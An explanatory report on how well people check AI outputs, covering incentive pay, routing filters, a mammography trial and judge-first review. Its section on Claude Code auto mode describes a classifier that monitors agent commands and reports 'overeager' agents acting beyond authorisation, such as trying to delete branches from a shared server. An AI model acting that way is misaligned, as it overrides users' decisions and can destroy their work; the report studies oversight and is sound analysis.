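An employer could try to get reviewers to check more carefully by paying a bonus for correct work. Bastani and Cachon, of the Wharton School, argue that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves. They call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

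Suppose a careful check costs the reviewer $1 of effort and catches every error, while a careless one takes no effort and catches none. The employer cannot see how carefully the reviewer works, so it pays a bonus for every output that turns out to be correct. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a careless reviewer collects the bonus for 99% of outputs. Careful checking raises the chance of a bonus by one percentage point, so the bonus must be at least $100 to make up for the $1 of effort.

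| AI error rate | Smallest bonus per correct output | Bonuses for 1,000 outputs | Errors caught | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| 1% | $100 | $100,000 | 10 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

The effort is worth only $1,000 in every row. Almost all the rest of the money pays reviewers for outputs the AI got right without their help.

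More elaborate bonus schemes do not remove the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of sustaining any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate, p, approaches zero. Simple bonuses have to grow at least in proportion to 1/p, though other schemes may grow more slowly. The proof covers random spot checks and comparisons between reviewers, because these too reward accuracy. It assumes that payments cannot be negative. A large enough fine for each missed error would motivate the reviewer, but few employers could collect a fine many times larger than the pay for the job.

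The argument is about rational people who respond to money, but real reviewers may also care about patients, pupils or their own reputation. In the laboratory, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009, *Homo economicus in visual search*) found that a higher reward for finding rare targets could offset the low-prevalence effect and restore detection. This fits the paradox, since rarer targets needed larger rewards. It does not show that a bonus would work as well for AI drafts, and bonuses do not always improve checking.

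*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) presents an economic model in which AI makes adequate work much easier but leaves careful work relatively hard. Workers then have more to gain by doing only an adequate job, and employers must pay more to get careful work. Some firms may instead offer low-paid, low-effort jobs, even where careful work would have created more value.

### Proposed remedies

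Yin and colleagues propose that the employer make the AI give a wrong answer on a small, random share of tasks and pay the reviewer a bonus for each of these errors they correct. In the $1 example, the employer could plant errors in 5% of outputs and pay $20 for each one caught. A careful reviewer would then expect to earn $1 per output, enough to cover the effort. For 1,000 outputs, the bonuses would come to $1,000 whether the AI's own error rate was 10% or 0.1%. The reviewer must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, or they could earn the bonus by checking only for planted ones.

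A bounty for each genuine correction would also avoid the runaway cost in this example, because the employer would pay nothing for outputs that were right from the start. At a 1% error rate, ten bounties of $100 would cost $1,000 per 1,000 outputs. At 0.1%, the bounty would have to be $1,000, and the reviewer would earn it only once per 1,000 outputs on average, so their income would depend heavily on luck. The employer would also have to confirm that each correction was justified.

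Another option is to reduce the effort a check requires. Cachon recommends anything that makes inspection faster or easier, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*. If a careful check cost the reviewer 20 cents instead of $1, every bonus in the table would fall by four-fifths, but the bonus needed would still rise as errors became rarer.

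Knowledge at Wharton also recommends AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors, but it does not describe an experiment that tested this advice. The article also notes that some firms may choose a less reliable AI system to keep people engaged, an idea that an earlier experiment popularized.

### The recruiters who relied on a better AI

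In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. Dell'Acqua could check their decisions against the applicants' test scores. Some recruiters worked alone. The rest received recommendations from a system that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and they knew which figure applied. All could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

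Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% system spent about 10 seconds more, while those with the 85% system spent slightly less than those without AI. Recruiters with the 85% system also followed its advice more often. These results suggest that people make less effort when they think an AI system is more accurate. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) similarly found that people reduced their effort when an AI prediction was confident.

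The experiment offers only weak evidence for its bolder and better-known claim, that recruiters with the more accurate AI made worse decisions. Recruiters made the right choice about 72% of the time without AI, 75% with the less accurate system and 74% with the more accurate one. The difference between the two systems was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.5). Dell'Acqua found a clearer difference on a ten-point scale that also took account of the recruiters' confidence, but its statistical significance was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

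Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% system would have done much better without the recruiters, who overruled it often enough to lower accuracy to 74%. On these results, an employer who wanted the best decisions would not have chosen the weaker system. Collins also notes that the recruiters were told that one system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the other had performed "well" and made "some". This wording, rather than the accuracy figures, may have changed how hard the recruiters worked. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

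### Quotas, long sessions and breaks

A daily quota limits checking time whatever the reviewer's motives. In the worked example from the start, one reviewer read 1,000 drafts a day and caught 70% of the errors. An eight-hour day allows 29 seconds per draft. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, a 29-second check catches about 9%. To reach 70%, the organisation would need about 100 hours of review a day, or more than 12 full-time reviewers. A single reviewer could reach 70% only if errors took an average of 24 seconds to find.

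This effect of quotas is calculated from the search formula, not measured. It shows that, before setting a quota, an organisation should find out how long reviewers take to find a typical error. Huang and colleagues cite research in which people checked AI outputs less closely under time pressure, which is consistent with the calculation.

Generative AI can make the problem worse by producing drafts faster than people can read them. Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, describe 50-page reports that take less than half an hour to generate and hours to review. They estimate that reviewers once did about 20% of the work on an advanced draft and now do more than 80%. Some reviewers cannot keep up and let material through. The account comes from a panel discussion with people in industry, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. The recommendation to budget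 for review time is reasonable but not based on an experiment.

Long sessions may reduce reviewers' performance less than the classic vigilance experiments suggest. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, mammogram readers' performance mostly improved over a batch. The paper's likely explanations are that a mammogram, unlike a radar signal, stays visible, that readers can look for as long as they need, and that they may care more about the result. It also cites a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who worked at their own pace and showed limited evidence of a decline.

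Dell'Acqua's recruiters also spent less time on applications in the second half of the main task than in the first, but they were no less accurate. Their whole session lasted about an hour. People who review AI drafts at their own pace are more like these groups than like radar operators, so there is little support for applying a fixed limit of 20 or 30 minutes from vigilance research to them. A full day of reading drafts could still tire them in ways that an hour does not.

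It is also hard to say how often reviewers should take breaks. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of research on work schedules, describes the findings on how long people can work without a break as apparently contradictory, possibly because the studies covered different kinds of work. Instead of using a break interval from another job, an organisation could compare the share of errors its own reviewers catch early and late in a session. The same comparison would show whether rotating reviewers between tasks is worth the disruption. If the catch rate does not fall during a session, rotation cannot help by restoring it, though it might help for other reasons.

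Making reviewers accountable for escaped errors should, in theory, make checking seem worthwhile to them even when errors are rarer. The reviewer who bore only 60 of the 600 minutes would check far more if all 600 counted. But the students who inspected circuit boards did not search longer for a single fault when the costs changed. A reviewer with 29 seconds per draft also has little time to check more, so accountability without extra time could simply move the blame to the reviewer.

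If errors are equally likely in every draft and time is short, brief checks of every draft catch more errors under the search formula than longer checks of a few. Checking all 1,000 drafts for 29 seconds each catches about 9% of the errors, while checking 80 of them for six minutes each catches less than 6%. In practice, just opening the medication list may take most of the 29 seconds, and a check that short might find nothing. Longer checks are also better if the organisation can tell in advance which 80 drafts are most likely to be wrong.

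## Choosing which outputs a person reviews

Routing means using a rule or a model to decide which outputs a person reviews and how closely. A clinic might require a physician to review every letter that mentions a dose but send appointment reminders without review. A model might give each draft a risk score. Drafts below a threshold would then skip review or get a quick look, and the rest would get a full review. In both cases, the reviewer can spend longer on fewer drafts.

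### What a filter gains and loses

In the worked example, a reviewer who reads all 1,000 drafts catches 7 of the 10 errors. Suppose a filter sends the reviewer only 200 drafts, which contain 9 of the errors. The prevalence of errors among the drafts the reviewer sees rises from 1% to 4.5%. The tenth error is in one of the 800 drafts that nobody reads, so the reviewer cannot catch it.

The overall catch rate is the product of two shares:

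overall catch rate = share of errors the filter sends on × share of those errors the reviewer catches

The reviewer therefore has to catch more than seven-ninths (78%) of the errors in the 200 drafts to find more errors than by reading everything. A reviewer who still caught 70% would find an average of 6.3 errors a day, slightly fewer than before, but would read only a fifth as much.

Higher prevalence should help reviewers catch errors, but perhaps not by enough. If drafts followed the same pattern as the earlier picture-search results, the catch rate at 4.5% prevalence would be between 70% and 84%, and the reviewer would find between 6.3 and 7.6 of the 10 errors. Those figures give little reason to install the filter just because errors are rare.

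A better reason to use the filter is that it saves time. If reviewing an output still takes five minutes on average, catching seven errors a day takes 25 hours of review with the filter instead of 100. The table shows the same calculation for other hypothetical filters.

| Drafts sent on | Errors among them | Prevalence | Catch rate needed to find 7 errors | Review time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
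| 1,000 (no filter) | 10 | 1% | 70% | 100 hours |
| 500 | 10 | 2% | 70% | 50 hours |
| 200 | 9 | 4.5% | 78% | 25 hours |
| 100 | 8 | 8% | 88% | 17 hours |
| 50 | 7 | 14% | 100% | No amount is enough |

An organisation with a single reviewer and an eight-hour day could not catch seven errors with any of these filters, but a filter would still help. The reviewer would have 2.4 minutes for each of the 200 drafts instead of 29 seconds for each of the 1,000, and would catch about 3.4 errors instead of 0.9. These figures assume the errors the filter selects are as easy to find as those it misses. If the filter selected mainly obvious errors, the reviewer's catch rate would look good while the subtle errors went out unreviewed.

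### When the score does not track the errors

The filter in the example works well, since the 20% of drafts it selects contain 90% of the errors. Scores from language models do not reliably work this well. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. Yorke compared eight set-ups, which differed in, for example, the examples in the prompt and whether the model had to explain its reasoning. Their accuracy against human coders' labels was almost the same, between 68.2% and 70.3%.

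Yorke then applied one hypothetical review rule to all eight, under which a person reviews every output with a confidence score below 0.99. The share of outputs a person would review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

In the default set-up, the rule flagged 36% of the outputs, and 83.6% of the unflagged labels matched the human coding. A person who read only the flagged outputs would therefore not have seen about a third of the model's mismatches. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rule flagged only 0.9% of outputs and would have let through about 98% of the mismatches. Copying the threshold from the first set-up to the second would have left almost nothing for a person to review.

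Yorke points out that when the model reasons before answering, the procedure may take its score from a word that precedes the final answer, so that the score does not measure confidence in that answer. Other ways of extracting scores may work better, but this mistake is easy to make, and no one could have detected it from the accuracy figures.

Another possible filter is to run several set-ups and send a person only the outputs on which they disagree. In Yorke's data, the eight set-ups disagreed on 291 questions. On a further 191, all eight gave the same label but the human coders had chosen a different one. A reviewer who saw only the disagreements would have missed those 191, which make up just over half of the default set-up's mismatches. Some may not be real errors. For example, a question about a women's refuge in financial trouble can reasonably count as either crime or social welfare.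 But the set-ups all used the same model, so their agreement was weak evidence that a label was right. The same concern applies whenever one model both writes a draft and scores its risk.

Errors lost this way stay hidden unless someone also checks a sample of the outputs that pass, and even then, finding one can take several days. In the 1,000-draft example, a random check of 100 of the 800 passed drafts has a one-in-eight chance of including that day's lost error.

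### Mammograms with one reader or two

A Swedish trial called MASAI tested routing in a working health service. An AI system highlighted suspicious areas in mammograms and determined how many radiologists would read each one. The radiologists were looking for cancer, not for mistakes in AI outputs, so the results apply to AI review only by analogy.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. At least one radiologist therefore read every examination, unlike in the worked example, where some outputs passed the filter unread.

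*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers that screening detected. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

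| | AI-supported screening | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

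Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings, and screening was about as safe or safer. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse. The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper limit falls just inside that margin. The trial did not show that interval cancers became rarer. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

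The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031) but should be interpreted cautiously. Screening in the AI group found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93, calculated from the rates). If most of the extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, interval cancers should have fallen much further. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that the increase consisted mostly of small invasive cancers and included no extra low-grade cancers of the milk ducts, which makes needless diagnoses less of a concern but does not rule them out.

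These results may not be due to routing alone, because the AI group differed from the control group in other ways. Radiologists could see the risk score before and while they read. For examinations that scored 8 or more, the system marked suspicious areas, and radiologists were supposed to switch on these marks after finishing their own reading. The researchers also told radiologists to call back every woman in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

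Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to make use of the effect of prevalence. They hoped that radiologists who knew cancer was rare among low-risk examinations and more common among high-risk ones would raise fewer false alarms in the first group and miss fewer cancers in the second. The marks could also have helped, by drawing attention to a tumour that a radiologist had overlooked. The routing, the scores or the marks could therefore account for the extra cancers found. The routing clearly saved work, because most examinations had one reader instead of two. To find out how much it contributed to detection, a trial would need another group in which the score determined the number of readers but radiologists saw neither scores nor marks.

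The radiologists did not always follow the system's suggestions. They called back only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group, despite the instruction, and 2.1% of women overall.

Leaving low-risk examinations unread would save more work per examination but would certainly miss some cancers. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging*, a review, describes a study by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues in which a cautious threshold would have cut the workload by 17% and left 1% of the examinations with cancer unread. Such a cautious threshold hardly changes the radiologist's task, because the prevalence of cancer among the remaining examinations rises by only about a fifth.

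### Commands that a coding agent wants to run

Routing can also apply to actions that an AI system is about to take. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, can ask its user to approve commands before it runs them. In its newer auto mode, software makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions:

- Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check, as do actions that the user has specifically allowed.
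- Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect them later with version control.
- Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks the action.

The first two tiers depend on what an action could damage, not on how likely it is to be wrong. An agent may well make more mistakes in edits than in shell commands, but a bad edit is usually easy to undo.

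The classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or flag the action, with instructions to flag it when in doubt. If it flags the action, it considers the same information again, reasoning step by step, and makes a final decision. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code, and misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised. In one of these, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete them from the shared server.

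| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

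The second stage shows how much a threshold can change a reviewer's work. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 actions are overeager and that a person reviews whatever the classifier flags. With the first stage alone, the person would review about 860 actions, of which 9 (about 1%) were overeager. With both stages, the person would review about 48, of which 8 (17%) were overeager. One more overeager action would go unflagged, but the person would review about 800 fewer harmless ones.

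Auto mode rarely involves a person, even when the classifier blocks an action. The agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user for permission. Manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The classifier therefore replaces most human review instead of concentrating it on the riskiest actions.

### How often testers stopped a dangerous command

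Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the classifier with people. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

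The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped six that the classifier allowed.

By these counts, the testers would also have added little as a second check. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers caught 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too, although the testers caught too few of them to be sure.

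Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. The obvious explanation is that approving many harmless commands made approval a habit. But hasty testers may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could account for some of the decline.

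The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss, but the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Anthropic sells Claude Code and ran the study to support a change to the product. The testers worked on code that was not theirs and would lose nothing if a command deleted it. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, not false alarms, though the 0.4% rate on employees' actions suggests the classifier was not blocking everything.

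Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, this evidence comes from actual work, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also do not cover sessions that the safety systems did not flag.

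### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click through without reading. That may well be true, but the approval rate cannot establish it, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful user would approve those too.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous. One user reads every prompt and rejects all 10, along with 20 harmless commands out of caution. Another reads nothing and rejects 30 at random. Both approve 97% of the commands, but the first catches all 10 dangerous ones and the second catches 0.3 on average. To tell these users apart, one has to know which commands were dangerous, as the researchers did in the experiment with testers.

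Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, so these users evidently do not approve everything the agent shows them. They may read plans more closely because plans appear less often, explain what the agent intends and arrive while users can still change its direction. But users also have more reasons to reject a plan. They may turn down a safe plan because another approach would be neater, whereas taste seldom affects whether they approve a request to list the files in a folder. We cannot tell how much of the difference comes from attention without knowing how many plans and requests deserved rejection.

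Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts had become a nuisance. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission checks. To avoid the prompts, these users had in effect built their own filters, which let dangerous commands through along with harmless ones.

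### Sending work to a person because the stakes are high

Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers depend on. Its earlier account also says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of such changes.

Lijo's break-even formula gives a reason for this advice. In the earlier example, an escaped error cost 600 minutes, so checking was worthwhile only above an error rate of 0.85%. The 800 drafts that the filter passed contain one error, a rate of 0.125%, so leaving them unread makes sense. If an escaped error cost 6,000 minutes, the threshold would be 0.083%, and the same 800 drafts would be worth checking. A filter that uses only the probability of an error will wrongly pass drafts in such cases.

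The formula assumes that the reviewer searches, which most of the testers seemingly did not. Sending a dangerous command to a person achieves little if they have already handled 50 other prompts that afternoon. People would probably do better with a few high-stakes requests a day, clearly separated from routine ones, but Anthropic's experiment did not test this.

### A person, the AI system or both

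In the designs discussed so far, the person always sees the AI system's work. An organisation could also give some cases to a person who does not see the AI system's conclusions, and let the AI system decide others alone. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested these options with 227 radiologists, who estimated the probability of various abnormalities in chest X-rays. In some cases they saw an AI system's estimates, and in some they saw the patient's clinical history.

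The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Yet seeing its estimates did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the system's. The radiologists became more accurate when the system predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, but less accurate when its prediction was uncertain.

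Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI system's estimate too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two estimates as independent although both came largely from the same image. For example, suppose an abnormality is present in half of all patients, and a radiologist and an AI system each estimate a 60% probability that a patient has it because of the same faint shadow. If the two estimates were based on independent evidence, the combined probability would be about 69%. Because both are based on the same shadow, it is still 60%.

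The researchers then calculated the best way to assign cases, given how the radiologists had behaved. Under that assignment, the AI system decides alone when it is confident, most of the remaining cases go to a radiologist who does not see its estimate, and few go to one who does. If missing an abnormality is harmful enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases. They can contribute because they can use the clinical history, which improved their accuracy and which the AI system did not have.

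Agarwal and colleagues then tested several such arrangements in the fact-checking experiment from *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. About 2,000 American adults judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had first adjusted these probabilities so that, for instance, about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true.

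| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI on every statement | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

When people had to decide every case, seeing the AI's estimate helped them, but they still did slightly worse than the AI alone. They overruled it too often when its confidence was high, mainly because they overrated what they had found out for themselves. Letting the AI decide the high-confidence cases raised accuracy to nearly 75%. Showing people its estimates for the remaining cases then made no detectable difference, because an estimate near 50% gives them little information.

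Human review improves accuracy less when the model is better. Agarwal and colleagues calculated its effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which got 86.4% of the statements right when it could search the web. The best arrangement would still send 13.9% of statements to people but would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. They did not rerun the experiment with the newer model, so the calculation assumes that people would respond to its estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

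These results support routing in tasks with a yes-or-no answer and a trustworthy probability. Yorke's experiment shows that a raw confidence score may not be trustworthy as a probability, so an organisation would first have to compare the scores with the actual error rates in its own work. Routing works less well for a letter to a patient. The letter can be wrong in many places, and giving it to "a person alone" would mean asking the physician to write it from scratch, which would use up the time the AI draft was meant to save. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their conclusion may not hold for generative AI.

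## Asking for the reviewer's own judgement first

Judge-first review is a compromise between leaving a case to a person alone and showing them the AI's answer from the start. The reviewer does see the answer, but only after recording one of their own. It is one form of cognitive forcing, a general term for measures that make people think for themselves at the moment of decision. A school could use it for grading as follows:

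1. The teacher sees the student's exercise but not the AI system's grade.
2. The teacher records a grade, say 8 out of 10, and how confident they are in it.
3. The software shows the AI system's grade, which is 5.
4. The teacher keeps the 8 or changes it, and the software stores both answers.

The teacher has to add up the marked answers to produce a grade, so they cannot approve the 5 without looking at the exercise. When the 5 appears, its disagreement with their own grade is also obvious.

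### How an answer seen first steers the reviewer

The method assumes that an AI answer influences people more when they have not yet thought about the case. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed how strong that influence can be in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram appeared beside a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 of these ratings were right, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

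| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Diagnostic Imaging points out that the radiologists never read mammograms without suggestions. The gap may come partly from right suggestions helping them, not only from wrong ones misleading them.

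Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) compared mammogram reading with and without AI in *Automation bias in action*. Ten British screening readers read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that their gaze settled on slightly fewer points per second in these cases with AI (0.44) than without it (0.47).

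When the tool wrongly marked healthy breasts, however, readers correctly cleared more of those cases with it than without it (39%, up from 21%). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the tool placed three marks, none with a suspicion score above 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, but only two did with AI, perhaps because the low scores reassured readers.

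AI can also steer people's attention helpfully. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. But a radiologist who looks less at unmarked areas is less likely to find what the AI missed. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that Gommers and colleagues were testing whether to show AI results immediately or only on request.

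Experience sometimes protects people better than it did in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of brain scans without an aneurysm as unremarkable when they read them unaided, but only 23% when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Each group had only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

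### The early evidence in favour

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known experiment in favour of cognitive forcing, reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

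In two versions of the task, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Three others used cognitive forcing. One was judge-first review, one made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and one showed it only if they clicked a button. The table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
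| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rating of the system as complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but on the questions the AI got wrong, people still did much better without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with cognitive forcing were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. If that rough calculation is correct, forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. These effects nearly cancelled out because the AI was wrong a quarter of the time. With an AI system that is wrong 1% of the time, the losses would outweigh the gains unless a missed error did far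 more harm than a needless correction.

Users were also less satisfied with the forcing versions, which they found more complex. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the versions they liked and trusted least. The forcing versions mostly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing versions, so their experiment does not show that judging first works better than a 30-second wait.

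### What happens when the AI's answer appears

Judge-first review can fail at the last step if reviewers ignore a correct AI answer or switch to a wrong one.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. The eight who judged first changed 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with it. They agreed with the AI less often than the radiologists who saw its answers from the start, whether it was right or wrong, and considered it less useful. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, they were right somewhat more often when the AI was wrong (66% versus 62%) and somewhat less often when the AI was right (94% versus 96%). Judging first did not take noticeably longer, although reading times varied widely.

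In an experiment with members of the public, however, some people who judged first abandoned the right verdict after seeing the AI's wrong one. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 people judge the guilt of defendants from witness statements, with a supposed AI system that was wrong in the last of three cases. In that case, 66% of those who judged first initially gave the right verdict, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's answer. After the judge-first group saw the AI's answer and could confirm or change their own, only 43% were right, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step, a difference that was not statistically significant.

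Of the 74 people in the judge-first group, 10 ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong verdict, 32 gave the right verdict, and the remaining 32 chose "medium" probability of guilt. The wrong answer seems to have made people unsure more often than it persuaded them.

Judging first may also lead reviewers to make less use of good advice. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared judging first with using the AI first in a trial where 70 physicians diagnosed written cases with an assistant based on GPT-4. Physicians who used the AI from the start scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The assistant scored close to 90% on its own, so following it was usually sensible.

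The trial also revealed a design fault. Physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the assistant together with the case. The assistant had instructions to analyse the case independently, but in 48% of a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses. When the AI went first, before seeing a physician's answer, its list included all three of a judge-first physician's diagnoses in only 3% of cases. For the comparison to be meaningful, the software has to generate the AI's answer without access to the reviewer's.

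*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports another negative result, from an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forms of cognitive forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI system

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether judging first helps doctors when a reliable AI system breaks down. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal.

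Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened first, gave a classification and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer, could replay the recording and gave a final classification. Everyone had read that the system was 96% accurate in validation tests, but the researchers had set its answers to be correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

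Participants' average accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They were more accurate than the AI in the last three blocks, so they rejected many of its errors. But the judge-first group's initial answers, given before they saw the AI's, did not become significantly less accurate. The participants could still classify the sounds, and many abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones.

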